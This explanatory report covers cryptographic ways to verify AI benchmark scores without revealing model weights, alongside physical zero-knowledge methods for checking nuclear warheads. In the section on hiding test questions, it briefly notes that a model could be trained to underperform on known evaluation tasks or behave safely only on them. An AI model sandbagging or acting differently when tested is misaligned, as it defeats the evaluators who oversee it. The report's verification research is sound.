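# Zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation for proving AI evaluation results

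## What does it mean to prove a test result without showing the model?

Zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation are two families of cryptographic protocols for getting a trustworthy result from secret data. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result while keeping their inputs private from each other. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, but general-purpose versions were long only of theoretical interest. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) estimates that a naive implementation would take trillions of years, even for a very short computation. Both tools have since become efficient enough for researchers to apply them to AI models, so a developer might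 be able to prove how a model performed without handing it over.

### A score that outsiders cannot check

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 92% on a safety test. A government institute wants to rely on that number but will not take the developer's word for it, and the developer refuses to hand over the model.

The developer is guarding a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful text, and anyone who copies them has the model. To answer a question, software first cuts the text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and gives each a number. It then runs a forward pass, which multiplies and adds those numbers with the weights, layer after layer, to rate every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the pass again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes.

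A benchmark adds a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule. If a safety test contains 500 requests for dangerous help and the model refuses 460 of them, its score is 92%.

Most outside evaluators have what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access, meaning they send questions through an interface and read the replies. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that this exposes every question to the model's owner in plain text. The evaluator also can't be sure which model replied. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a provider could route a request to a cheaper model and the reply would still look competent. Getting the weights would solve both problems, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights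 so that a benchmark could stay secret.

That leaves the developer's own report. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) write in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a dishonest provider can make up the answers or the average. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, makes a similar complaint about system cards, the documents in which labs publish safety assessments: no outsider can confirm that the tested system is the one they are using, or that the transcript is complete.

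Cryptography can address invented scores and swapped models, but a genuine score can also mislead. Trask and colleagues cite a leading lab that tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. That score was genuine, so a proof of correct calculation would not have exposed the selection.

### Commitments and proofs

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights so nobody can later change them unnoticed. If the developer commits to one model on Monday and tests a tamer one on Friday, the tamer model's weights will not match the commitment.

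The simplest commitment is a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone with the file can compute but nobody can feasibly reverse. South and colleagues use a hash of the model's weights. However, someone with a good guess at the hidden data can hash the guess and see whether it matches. Nobody will guess a whole model, but some systems round the weights to integers of limited size (quantization) and commit to them one row at a time, which leaves far fewer possibilities for each commitment. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving claims about a language model's training, therefore mixes a fresh random number into each row's commitment, so that an auditor who guesses a row's values cannot confirm the guess.

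The developer is the prover, who makes a claim and supports it with a proof, and the institute is the verifier, who checks the proof. A card trick illustrates what each can expect. The prover draws a card from a pack of 52, keeps it face down, and wants to show that it is red. The prover then finds all 26 black cards among the other 51 and lays them on the table.

- Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest prover's true claim with high probability. If the hidden card is red, the 26 black cards are there to lay out.
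- Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with very small probability. If the hidden card is black, the prover can find only 25.
- Zero-knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true. The hidden card could still be any heart or diamond.

In the safety test, the institute accepts the proof if the model did score 92%, almost certainly rejects it if the model scored 71%, and learns nothing about the weights beyond what the score implies. Cryptographers say a verifier learns nothing else if, knowing only that the claim is true, it could have written a realistic record of the whole exchange by itself.

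These guarantees protect only those who follow the protocol. Philippe, Barak and Glaser explain in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that a verifier who departs from the protocol loses the assurance of soundness, and a prover who does so loses the assurance of secrecy.

A cheating prover has no chance of success in the card trick, but usually has a small chance in a digital protocol. The verifier can shrink that chance by issuing more challenges. If a cheating prover passes each random challenge with probability 1/2, twenty independent challenges cut the chance of passing them all to (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

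### Proofs that rest on an assumption

Many practical systems weaken the guarantee further by being sound only against a prover with realistic computing power. Thaler calls these systems arguments and distinguishes them from interactive proofs, which are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. In an argument, bogus proofs of false statements may exist, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation.

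South and colleagues prove claims about AI models with a zkSNARK, which stands for zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means that the proof is short, and "non-interactive" means that the prover sends it as a single message, which other people can check later. Because a zkSNARK is an argument, confidence in a score proved this way rests partly on a mathematical assumption, for instance that nobody can find two different files with the same hash. Anyone who broke the relevant assumption could forge a proof of a 100% score.

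Some concession of this kind is hard to avoid. According to Ilango's *Gödel in Cryptography*, Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren showed in 1994 that zero-knowledge proofs must give up two features of ordinary mathematical proofs: the certainty that no proof of a false statement exists, and delivery in one message. Ilango recovers both, but only for a modified guarantee called "effectively zero-knowledge".

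### One party's secret, or several

MPC is for a different situation, in which more than one party has something to hide. In the standard example, the millionaires' problem, two millionaires want to know who is richer, but neither will disclose a bank balance. A secure protocol lets them find out by exchanging messages, without a referee. The result is the same as if an incorruptible referee had taken both figures in private and announced only who was richer. For the safety test, the developer would input the weights, the institute would input the questions, and the agreed output would be the score.

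A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince others about a computation on its secret, while MPC lets several parties compute on all their secrets together. In a standard proof of a model's answers, the developer has to see the questions because it runs the model, but with MPC it doesn't have to see them. However, a zkSNARK can convince people who had no part in making it, whereas an MPC run ordinarily convinces only its participants.

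The basic MPC protocol also doesn't check whether the parties' inputs are truthful. A millionaire could overstate a balance, or a developer could enter a safer model than the one it sells, unless the parties check the input against an earlier commitment.

The two methods also differ in their overhead. Thaler describes general-purpose proof systems as computationally demanding mainly for the prover. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that a large part of MPC's overhead is communication between the parties.

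People who work on AI governance often describe the difference between MPC and zero-knowledge proofs in terms of input privacy and output verification. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) defines input privacy as the ability to process information "without gaining interpretable access to it", and lists MPC among the tools for it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) compares input privacy to the envelope around a letter, and output verification to a wax seal that shows nobody has tampered with it. MPC mainly provides input privacy, while a zero-knowledge proof lets others verify a result without seeing the prover's private inputs.

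### Why rival states want the same thing

Nuclear arms control has a version of this problem. The state that owns the warheads (the host, or prover) wants to show an inspector (the verifier) that an object is a real warhead without disclosing its design. The traditional answer is an information barrier, a device that measures sensitive data but displays only an agreed result, such as a green or red light.

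Philippe and colleagues explain that such a device is hard to trust because whoever built it, or last had custody of it, could have rigged it. The host must be sure that it cannot leak the design, and the inspector must be sure that the light reflects a genuine measurement. The researchers' own work focuses on physical zero-knowledge proofs, in which no instrument ever records the secret.

Two states that agreed to test AI models before release would want the same sort of green light. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that future frontier models must be tested for how much they increase access to weapons of mass destruction. A state may refuse to hold back if it cannot check that its rival is holding back too. Yet neither state will want the other's inspectors to leave with its model weights. A leak is arguably more serious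 here than with warheads, because someone who steals a warhead design still needs fissile material and a factory, while someone who steals weights needs only computers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that nuclear negotiators faced the same tension between effective checks and the protection of state and commercial secrets.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects to the parallel because nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, while AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. This is a fair point about what a score means, and Baker and colleagues accept a version of it, saying that even a robustly verified score needs a separate analysis of whether the rule behind it addresses the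 danger. But whether a particular model obtained a particular score is a narrower question that is mostly arithmetic.

### The exact claim

The claim that the developer has to prove is this:

> The model with commitment C scores s on test D under scoring rule R.

Write W for the weights and f for the model's architecture, so that f(x, W) is the model's answer to question x. The test D is a list of N questions with reference answers, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N). The prover then claims to know weights W and a random value r that satisfy two conditions:

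- C = Com(W, r), where Com is the procedure that computes the commitment.
- s = R(f(x₁, W), y₁, …, f(x_N, W), y_N). For the safety test, R counts the refusals and divides by N.

Without C, the developer would have shown only that some model scores 92%. C also lets a customer ask later whether the model now answering has the same commitment. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes this use, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that the question of which version is running also drew considerable attention at a May 2026 meeting on AI verification, because modifying a model can invalidate its earlier test results.

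D and R matter just as much, because a developer free to choose them afterwards could pick easy questions or count a half-hearted warning as a refusal. A complete statement must also specify f, including any instructions placed before each question and how the software picks each token, since changes there can alter the answers.

The claim includes the word "know" because proving only that a matching file exists could be uninformative. A hash maps an unlimited supply of possible files onto a limited number of values, so some file that matches C will generally exist. Thaler gives the example of someone who has published the hash of a password and later wants to be recognised. They must prove that they know a password that produces that hash, since such a password may exist regardless of who is asking.

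### What may need hiding

The model's weights need to stay hidden from the verifier because they represent a massive investment and, Trask and colleagues add, because they could be put to dangerous uses. Even with the weights hidden, the proofs that South and colleagues generate reveal the model's general architecture, such as whether it is a transformer, the design behind most language models.

An evaluator may need to hide the test questions from the developer. If questions leak into training data, even by accident, they spoil the test. Trask and colleagues cite one investigation that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models, and another that found the leaks inflated scores more for larger models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the tasks could also deliberately train a model to underperform on them,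 or to behave safely only on them. Some questions are also too sensitive to share, and *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions evaluations that might include classified data. The main reason to consider MPC is that an ordinary zero-knowledge proof produced by the developer can hide the questions from the public but not from the developer.

The need to keep a model's individual answers secret is easier to overlook. South and colleagues note that a rival could train a copycat model on published answers. In a safety test, failing answers may themselves be dangerous material. Answers can also reveal secret questions, so an institute that hides its questions has reason to hide the answers from the developer too.

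When the answers are hidden, outsiders can see the average score but not the individual results behind it. South and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system whose overall accuracy conceals much better results for white and male faces. The output can also reveal private information, even if the calculation is kept secret. Two people who securely compute the average of their salaries can each work out the other's. Similarly, the score on a single-question test reveals whether the model passed that question, even if the protocol hides its answer.

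## How does a physical zero-knowledge check of a warhead work?

Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry nuclear weapons, and negotiators counted each one as carrying an agreed number of warheads. A future treaty may also limit warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement. Inspectors would then have to confirm that individual warheads are real, because the inspected country could otherwise send dummies for dismantlement and keep the real ones. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, review two ways of doing this, attribute checks and template checks.

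### Attribute checks and template checks

An attribute check tests whether an object has properties that both sides agree a warhead should have. A Russian system called AVNG, which American weapons laboratories helped to develop, checks that the object contains plutonium, that the plutonium's mass is above 2 kg, and that its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1. The inspector needs no secret reference data and can try the device on an unclassified object first. However, Glaser, Barak and Goldston pointed out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that a host who knows the thresholds also knows which fakes will pass. A 2.1 kg lump of plutonium with the right isotope ratio would pass all three tests even if it didn't come from a warhead.

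A template check compares a "fingerprint" of the object, usually its pattern of radiation, with the fingerprint of a reference item that the inspector believes to be genuine. In a blind test that Yan and Glaser describe, a system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory told 16 types of weapons and components apart. Specialists generally consider template checks harder to fool than attribute checks, but the fingerprint is itself a secret that somebody has to store and protect.

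Both kinds of check have therefore relied on information barriers, which show the inspector only a green or red light. In a paper in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), Philippe, Glaser and colleagues explain why an inspector might not trust the light. The host could alter a chip during manufacture in ways that tests at the time could not detect, and once the device has processed secret data, the host usually will not let the inspector examine it again. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted a measurement that never recorded a secret, so that the inspector could see all the data and test the detectors afterwards.

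### The marbles game

Their 2012 paper explains the idea with a game. Alice has two small bags with the same number of marbles, and she wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, and for each pair she pours the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine of the pairs and counts the marbles in them. If the two counts match in every pair, he can be fairly confident that they match in the tenth pair too, although he doesn't know how many marbles it holds. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob accepts her claim if the totals are equal.

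Suppose each bag contains 37 marbles and each of the last two buckets contains 4,812. After the bags are emptied into the buckets, Bob counts 4,849 marbles in each bucket and cannot tell how many came from the bags. He would learn something from a very small total, since a total of 40 would mean that the bag held at most 40. Alice can make such cases as rare as she likes by choosing the buckets' starting numbers from a wider range.

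If the bags really contain 37 and 30 marbles, Alice could put seven extra marbles in one bucket of one pair to hide the difference. Her cheating would go undetected only if Bob left that pair unopened, which has a probability of 1/10.

### Detectors that start at a random number

In the warhead version, a generator fires 14-million-electronvolt (14 MeV) neutrons at the object, and a bank of detectors on the far side counts those that get through. The counts form a radiograph, a shadow image like an X-ray, which would reveal the design. In the 2012 scheme, the host sets both detectors in each pair to the same random value before the measurement, just as Alice fills pairs of buckets. One detector in each pair then measures the reference item, and the other measures the item under inspection.

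The detectors also discard most of the digits in each count. A count of 137,531 has a random error of about 371, its square root, so its last digits are mostly noise. Its first digits could reveal sensitive design information. The detector therefore keeps only three binary digits from the middle, which give a number from 0 to 7, in this case 4.

If the detector started at 5, adding 4 takes it past 7, where it wraps round to 0, and it ends at 1. Every starting value was equally likely, so every final reading is equally likely too, and a single reading reveals nothing about the object. The other detector of the pair also started at 5, so it should end near 1 as well if the two items match. A large difference between the two readings means that the items differ.

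Glaser and colleagues simulated this scheme with a simplified model of a plutonium pit, the core of a warhead. The comparison revealed the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the replacement of the plutonium metal with plutonium dioxide or lead. The detectors were hypothetical, and electronic ones would have reintroduced the risk of tampered chips.

### Bubbles instead of electronics

A year later, the same researchers proposed a detector with no electronics in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013). It is a glass tube of gel filled with microscopic droplets of superheated liquid, which is above its boiling point but has not yet boiled. A sufficiently energetic neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble of vapour. The bubbles stay in place, so one tube can accumulate a neutron count over several exposures.

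They also changed what the host loads into the detectors. Instead of a random number, each detector receives the complement of the count that the host expects from the reference item:

> N_pre = N_max − N_exp

N_exp is the expected count behind the item at that position, and N_max is a count that both sides agree on in advance, normally what the detector would register with nothing in the beam. If N_max is 1,000, a detector behind a thick part of the warhead, where the host expects 300 bubbles, starts with 700. A detector behind a thinner part, where the host expects 600, starts with 400. After a measurement on a matching item, both detectors hold about 1,000 bubbles, as if the warhead had not been there.

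The INMM paper adapts the marbles game to this version. Alice says that two cups contain X marbles each and two buckets contain 100 − X each, and Bob decides at random which cup goes into which bucket. He should then count 100 marbles in each bucket. If the cups contain 40 and 50 marbles, Alice can prepare buckets of 60 and 50, but half the time Bob will pair them the wrong way and find 110 and 90. After five rounds he has a better than 95% chance of catching her.

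Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) brought the scheme to a wider audience in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature*. Their calculations covered both neutrons that pass through the object and neutrons it emits, and showed that the method could detect whether material had been diverted from a test object while revealing nothing about a genuine one.

### An inspection from start to finish

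*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes how an inspection could run. The host presents n items. One is the reference, and the other n − 1 are supposed to be identical to it.

1. The two sides agree on N_max and on a statistical test. The host makes a batch of detectors and measures how sensitive each one is. The inspector chooses which of them to use and can take the rest home to check the host's figures.
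2. The host takes many radiographs of other items of the same type, at all the angles and neutron energies that the inspector might ask for. From these the host works out the complement and, without the inspector present, preloads n sets of detectors for each combination of angle and energy.
3. The inspector names an angle and an energy. The host brings out the n sets for that combination, under opaque covers, and the inspector assigns them to the n items at random.
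4. The host exposes each item to the neutron beam with its assigned detectors behind it. Both sides monitor the beam with their own instruments, so the inspector knows that a measurement is taking place and that the dose is right.
5. Both sides count the bubbles and run the agreed test on the counts. The inspector can then select some detectors for a further check: pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets, and a new exposure shows whether the detector works as the host said.
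6. The inspector can ask for another round, at the same angle and energy or at different ones.

The covers in step 3 matter because a preload is as sensitive as the warhead design. Anyone who knows N_max and can count the bubbles before the exposure can subtract that count from N_max to get the radiograph.

The random assignment protects the inspector. A host with a fake warhead could preload one set of detectors with the fake's complement, so that the fake would produce a flat picture. But the host has to prepare that set before knowing which item it will go behind, and if it ends up behind a genuine warhead, the counts will be wrong.

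### Why a matching item reveals nothing

Even with a perfect preload, the detectors will not all show exactly N_max, because neutrons arrive at random. Counts of independent events that occur at a constant average rate follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the mean is 1,000 bubbles, the typical deviation is the square root of 1,000, or about 32 bubbles.

This randomness could leak the secret. Suppose the host counted out exactly 700 bubbles for the thick part of the warhead and exactly 400 for the thinner part. Both detectors would average 1,000 after the exposure, but only the number of bubbles added by the exposure would vary. The count behind the thick part would typically vary by about 17, the square root of 300, and the count behind the thinner part by about 24, the square root of 600. An inspector who saw enough measurements could reconstruct the radiograph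 from the spread of the counts alone.

The remedy is to make the preload noisy too. The host exposes the empty detectors to the neutron source until they should hold 700 bubbles on average, and the actual number then also follows a Poisson distribution. The sum of two independent Poisson variables is another Poisson variable, so for a matching item:

> Poisson(N_max − N_ref) + Poisson(N_ref) = Poisson(N_max)

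Here N_ref is the reference item's average count at that position. It cancels out, leaving both the mean and the variance equal to N_max at every position. The inspector could have produced equally realistic data without the measurement, by drawing random numbers from a Poisson distribution with mean N_max. The measurement therefore meets cryptographers' standard for digital zero-knowledge proofs.

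In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe and colleagues distinguish two levels of this guarantee. A physical proof is perfectly zero-knowledge if the observations have exactly the same probability distribution for every object that has the property being checked. It is statistically zero-knowledge if the distributions are so close that nobody can tell them apart. The statistical version is useful because even warheads built from the same blueprint are never completely identical.

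The host also has to know N_ref accurately. An error in the host's original radiographs would be repeated in every preload and could become visible once the inspector had seen many genuine items. The host can reduce that risk by taking more radiographs beforehand.

### The odds of passing off a fake

Philippe and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on a cheating host's chance of success. They assume that for any significant alteration, there is some angle and energy at which the test misses the mismatch with probability at most β.

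Suppose the host presents s fakes. The best strategy is to prepare exactly s sets of detectors with the fakes' complement, because with any other number at least one item is certain to get the wrong kind of preload. The inspector's random assignment then matches every item to the right kind of preload with probability 1/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With ten items there are 252 ways to choose five but only ten ways to choose one or nine. The host therefore does best with a single fake, or with fakes of everything except the reference, and in both cases:

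> probability of evasion ≤ 1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With n = 10 and β = 0.1, the assignment favours the host one time in ten. In the other nine, the test misses the mismatch with probability 0.1. The host's total chance of cheating undetected is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the resulting 81% chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating, especially since a failed attempt could expose design information.

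A larger group of items helps the inspector a lot. With only one item and the reference, the same formula gives 0.55. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) asked in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* how quickly confidence would grow if a host presented ten items and ten preloads together, and the formula gives most of the answer.

Repeating the test further lowers a cheating host's odds of passing if the host prepares new preloads and the inspector makes a new random assignment each time. If the host has a 0.19 chance of passing each round, the chance of passing two is about 0.036 and of passing three about 0.007. But noise sometimes makes a genuine item fail. If that happens in 5% of rounds, a genuine item will pass three in a row only about 86% of the time, so the two sides need a rule for retesting failures instead of requiring the item to pass every round.

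Each round also takes much longer than in a digital proof. Marleau and colleagues, a panel mainly from Sandia National Laboratories, estimated that each measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, and doubted that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements per item.

### The experiment with metal cubes

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the measurement at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. A 2.54 cm thickness of steel removes 44% of the 14-MeV neutrons from the beam, while the same thickness of aluminium removes 27%. An aluminium hood hid the cubes, and a single row of seven bubble detectors stood behind them.

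*Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015) reported a first run, with an N_max of only 154. That was enough to detect the addition or removal of a steel cube. But when the researchers replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one, individual inspections did not always give a clear result, and they had to average the results of five.

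The researchers wanted more bubbles in the 2016 experiment, but bubbles hide one another in the photographs used for counting. They therefore kept each exposure to about 120 bubbles, repeated it ten times and added up the corrected counts, for an effective N_max of 1,191. This reduced the random noise from about 8% of the count to about 3%. They tested one item identical to the reference and four altered ones, using preloads made for the reference each time.

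| Item behind the hood | Test statistic | P |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identical to the reference | 6.60 | 0.474 |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | 453.35 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The test statistic measures how far the seven counts are from N_max relative to the expected noise. For a matching item, it should average about 7. P is the probability that a matching item would deviate at least that much by chance. The identical item's deviation was consistent with chance, and the researchers detected the first three alterations because their deviations were too large to plausibly be due to chance.

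The last alteration is a borderline case. A genuine item would look that unusual about once in 77 inspections, so an inspector who rejects items with P below 0.05 would catch the fake, but one who uses a threshold of 0.01 would accept it. Philippe and colleagues say the two sides' agreement determines whether this counts as a detection, and they recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

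The experiment paired every altered item with a preload made for the reference. It therefore tested how well the detectors register a mismatch, which gives a rough idea of β for these particular changes. It did not test a host who prepares a special preload for the fake. Protection against such a host depends on the random assignment and the formula above.

### From cubes to warheads

The experiment used simple objects at one angle and one neutron energy, and none of them contained nuclear material. Real warheads would require much finer measurements. According to simulations in the INMM paper, an N_max of 1,000 can be enough to detect the removal or replacement of a large amount of material. But the inspector might need an N_max of 32,000, about 27 times the total in the cube experiment, to have a 95% chance of detecting that someone had replaced 7% of roughly 8 kg of tungsten with lead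 in one place. Reaching that number with photographs of bubbles would be slow, and the researchers have considered measuring how much the gel swells or using magnetic resonance imaging.

A host might also replace one isotope with another without changing the object's shape. The same paper estimates that replacing uranium-235 with uranium-238 in a weapon component would roughly halve the rate of beam-induced fission. Extra detectors at the side of the object could detect this, but the cube experiment had none. Glaser, Philippe and d'Errico (2016) reported in *Zero-Knowledge Differential Isotopic Comparison of Special Nuclear Materials* that they were developing a bubble-detector method for detecting such substitutions.

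Princeton University (2016) listed further open questions when it announced the cube experiment, including whether inspectors could safely use a neutron beam on an actual warhead. This is also a template check, so it can show only that the items match the reference. Separate evidence is needed to show that the reference is authentic.

### When the picture isn't flat

Secrecy is guaranteed only if the item matches the reference and the host measures it correctly. If the item differs, the final picture shows the difference and reveals some information about the design. This deters cheating, but an honest host could also reveal design information by mistake.

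Marleau and colleagues examined how this might happen. If the warhead is slightly out of position, its internal edges show up as lines of detectors with too many bubbles next to lines with too few. If the beam delivers the wrong dose, part of the preload remains visible, and if the beam never comes on, the inspector sees the entire preload. Errors too small to fail any single test could still reveal the design if results were averaged over many inspections. The panel also thought that inspectors would want to see the equipment reject a fake before they trusted it, but a rejection is the kind of result that leaks information about the warhead.

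One remedy, which Glaser and colleagues had already suggested in 2013, is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. The inspector can still check whether the counts as a group follow the right distribution, but no longer knows which part of the warhead each count came from. Marleau and colleagues thought this could solve most of the problem, but were not sure that the spread of the counts would be harmless by itself.

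The host could also check the result for mistakes before the inspector sees it. Philippe and colleagues mention adding a commitment step for this purpose. Marleau and colleagues warn that a host who can withhold a bad result as an "error" can also withhold evidence of cheating. That would weaken the inspector's right to choose the detectors at the last minute, which the panel considered one of the most valuable parts of the scheme.

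## Which other physical methods have been tried, and what carries over to AI?

The bubble detectors that Philippe and colleagues used to compare objects are poor at detecting swapped isotopes (versions of an element with different numbers of neutrons), such as cheaper reactor-grade plutonium in place of weapons-grade, because fast neutrons pass through most heavy isotopes in nearly the same way. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has worked on measurements that tell isotopes apart. To protect the warhead's design, the host puts a secret piece of material in the beam with the warhead, so the detectors record only the two combined.

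### A foil that scrambles the signal

Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016), in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, proposed doing this with nuclear resonance fluorescence. A nucleus absorbs photons at a few sharply defined energies and then re-emits them, and each isotope has its own set of energies. The measurement has four steps:

1. A beam of high-energy X-rays passes through the reference warhead. Each isotope removes photons at its own energies, so the more of it there is, the fewer of those photons get through.
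2. The remaining photons hit a foil that contains the same isotopes. The host makes the foil and keeps its thickness secret.
3. The foil re-emits photons, and detectors count them. Lead shields keep the detectors from seeing the warhead directly.
4. The two sides repeat the measurement on the warhead under inspection, using the same foil, and compare the counts.

In simplified form, the count at one of an isotope's energies is:

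> S = S₀ · e^(−μD) · g(X)

S₀ depends on the strength of the beam, D is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead, μ is how strongly the isotope absorbs photons, and g(X) is the response of a foil of thickness X. The inspector sees the count S but knows neither D nor X. A warhead that lets through 40% of the photons gives the same count as one that lets through 80% in front of a foil that responds half as strongly. But g(X) is the same for the two warheads being compared, so it cancels when the inspector divides one count by the other, and any remaining difference comes from the warheads.

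In simulations for the 2016 proposal, which Danagoulian's slides summarise, replacing weapons-grade plutonium with uranium-238 changed the signal by 107 standard deviations. Replacing it with fuel-grade plutonium, a closer match, changed it by 14.6 standard deviations.

Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, then built the system. They had no access to warheads, so their reference item was a 3.18 mm thickness of depleted uranium between plastic sheets that stood in for explosives. The fake contained lead with the same mass per unit area. They compared items using this statistic:

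> ν = (T_cand − T_ref) / √(δT_cand² + δT_ref²)

T is the total count at six uranium-238 energies for the candidate or the reference, and δT is its uncertainty, so ν is the difference between the two totals, measured in standard deviations. Replacing all the uranium with lead gave ν values from 7.9 to 10.7, and replacing half of it gave 4.6. A genuine item measured on another day gave 1.7, mainly because the beam had changed. An alarm set at 3 would have caught every fake and cleared the genuine item. Measuring each item took about an hour.

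Real warheads are much thicker than these plates, and their uranium-235 and plutonium-239 give weaker signals. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could check one orientation of a uranium weapon in 15 to 20 minutes, but would need about five hours for the hardest plutonium design they considered.

Kemp and colleagues described the masking as provably secure, but Vavrek and colleagues say the method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees a whole spectrum instead of a pass or fail. Each isotope produces several peaks, and each peak gives the inspector an equation. With enough equations, the inspector might be able to solve for D. The host can prevent this by adding plates of unknown thickness ΔD to the beam, so the inspector can work out only the sum D + ΔD. The experiment left these plates out to keep the beam strong. The background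 between the peaks may also contain information, and Vavrek and colleagues call for a thorough analysis of it.

### Slow neutrons and a secret filter

Nuclei have similar resonances for slow neutrons. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, simulated a check using neutrons of 1 to 10 electronvolts, less than a millionth of the energy of those in the bubble-detector experiment. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so the arrival times show which energies the object absorbed.

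The secret material was a plutonium mask, thick where the pit is thin and vice versa. The mask serves the same purpose as the preloaded bubbles, because the pit and mask together should look like a flat plate. In the simulation, they looked like one to within the expected noise. About 100,000 neutrons were enough to detect a reactor-grade pit at five standard deviations.

An inspector could still put an upper limit on the mass of plutonium. Hecla and Danagoulian argue that a limit of 10 kg, for example, would be useless, because a pit of this kind needs about 6 kg to reach critical mass anyway. To hide the isotopes as well, the host adds a slab of unknown composition. The inspector's uncertainty about the proportion of plutonium-239 in the pit is then:

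> Δr = (y/x)(r_max − r_min)

Here x is the thickness of the pit and mask, y is the thickness of the slab, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest plausible proportions. With x at 5 cm and y at 2 cm, the simulated inspector could narrow the proportion only to between 70% and 93%. A thicker slab would widen the range.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) reports a laboratory test of a simpler version, with a flat filter instead of a shaped mask and a detector that recorded no image. A cylinder with 27 mm of molybdenum and 3 mm of tungsten stood in for a pit of 90% plutonium-239 and 10% plutonium-240. The table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference from the reference at least as large as the one measured.

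| Item | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Identical cylinder | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Box with the same layers | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cylinder, half tungsten | 0.00 | not needed | not needed |
| Cylinder, nine-tenths tungsten | 0.00 | not needed | not needed |

The measurements with the wrong proportion of tungsten took about five minutes each. The box passed when the beam hit it head-on, because it was as thick as the cylinder in that direction, but it failed as soon as the researchers turned it. The host therefore must not know the angles in advance. Turning wouldn't catch every fake, because hollow spheres with walls of the same thickness but different radii look alike from every side. The inspector would also need to shift the object at random.

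The host must supply a new filter for each angle, because an inspector who saw several angles through the same filter could start to work out the pit's shape. Even then, the inspector can infer the combined contents of the pit and filter, but in simulations with a 1.8 kg plutonium filter, the pit's own mass could have been anything from zero to well above the critical mass. Engel and Danagoulian say they aim to protect most of the useful information and do not claim a zero-knowledge proof. The host must also remove the pit from the warhead first, because 6.5 cm of explosive would weaken the beam about a thousandfold.

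These experiments all used digital electronics, which a suspicious state might not trust. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, replaced them with about 500 simple components, such as resistors and transistors, that are large enough to X-ray one by one. The circuit counts neutrons in two agreed time windows and discards the rest. One window covers an energy at which uranium-235 absorbs neutrons, and the other an energy at which neither uranium isotope has a resonance.

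The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. The test used real weapon material, but the enriched sample was a foil 0.7 mm thick, and the researchers have not yet tested the circuit against fakes with the wrong shape. They also left out data from days when the neutron source was unstable.

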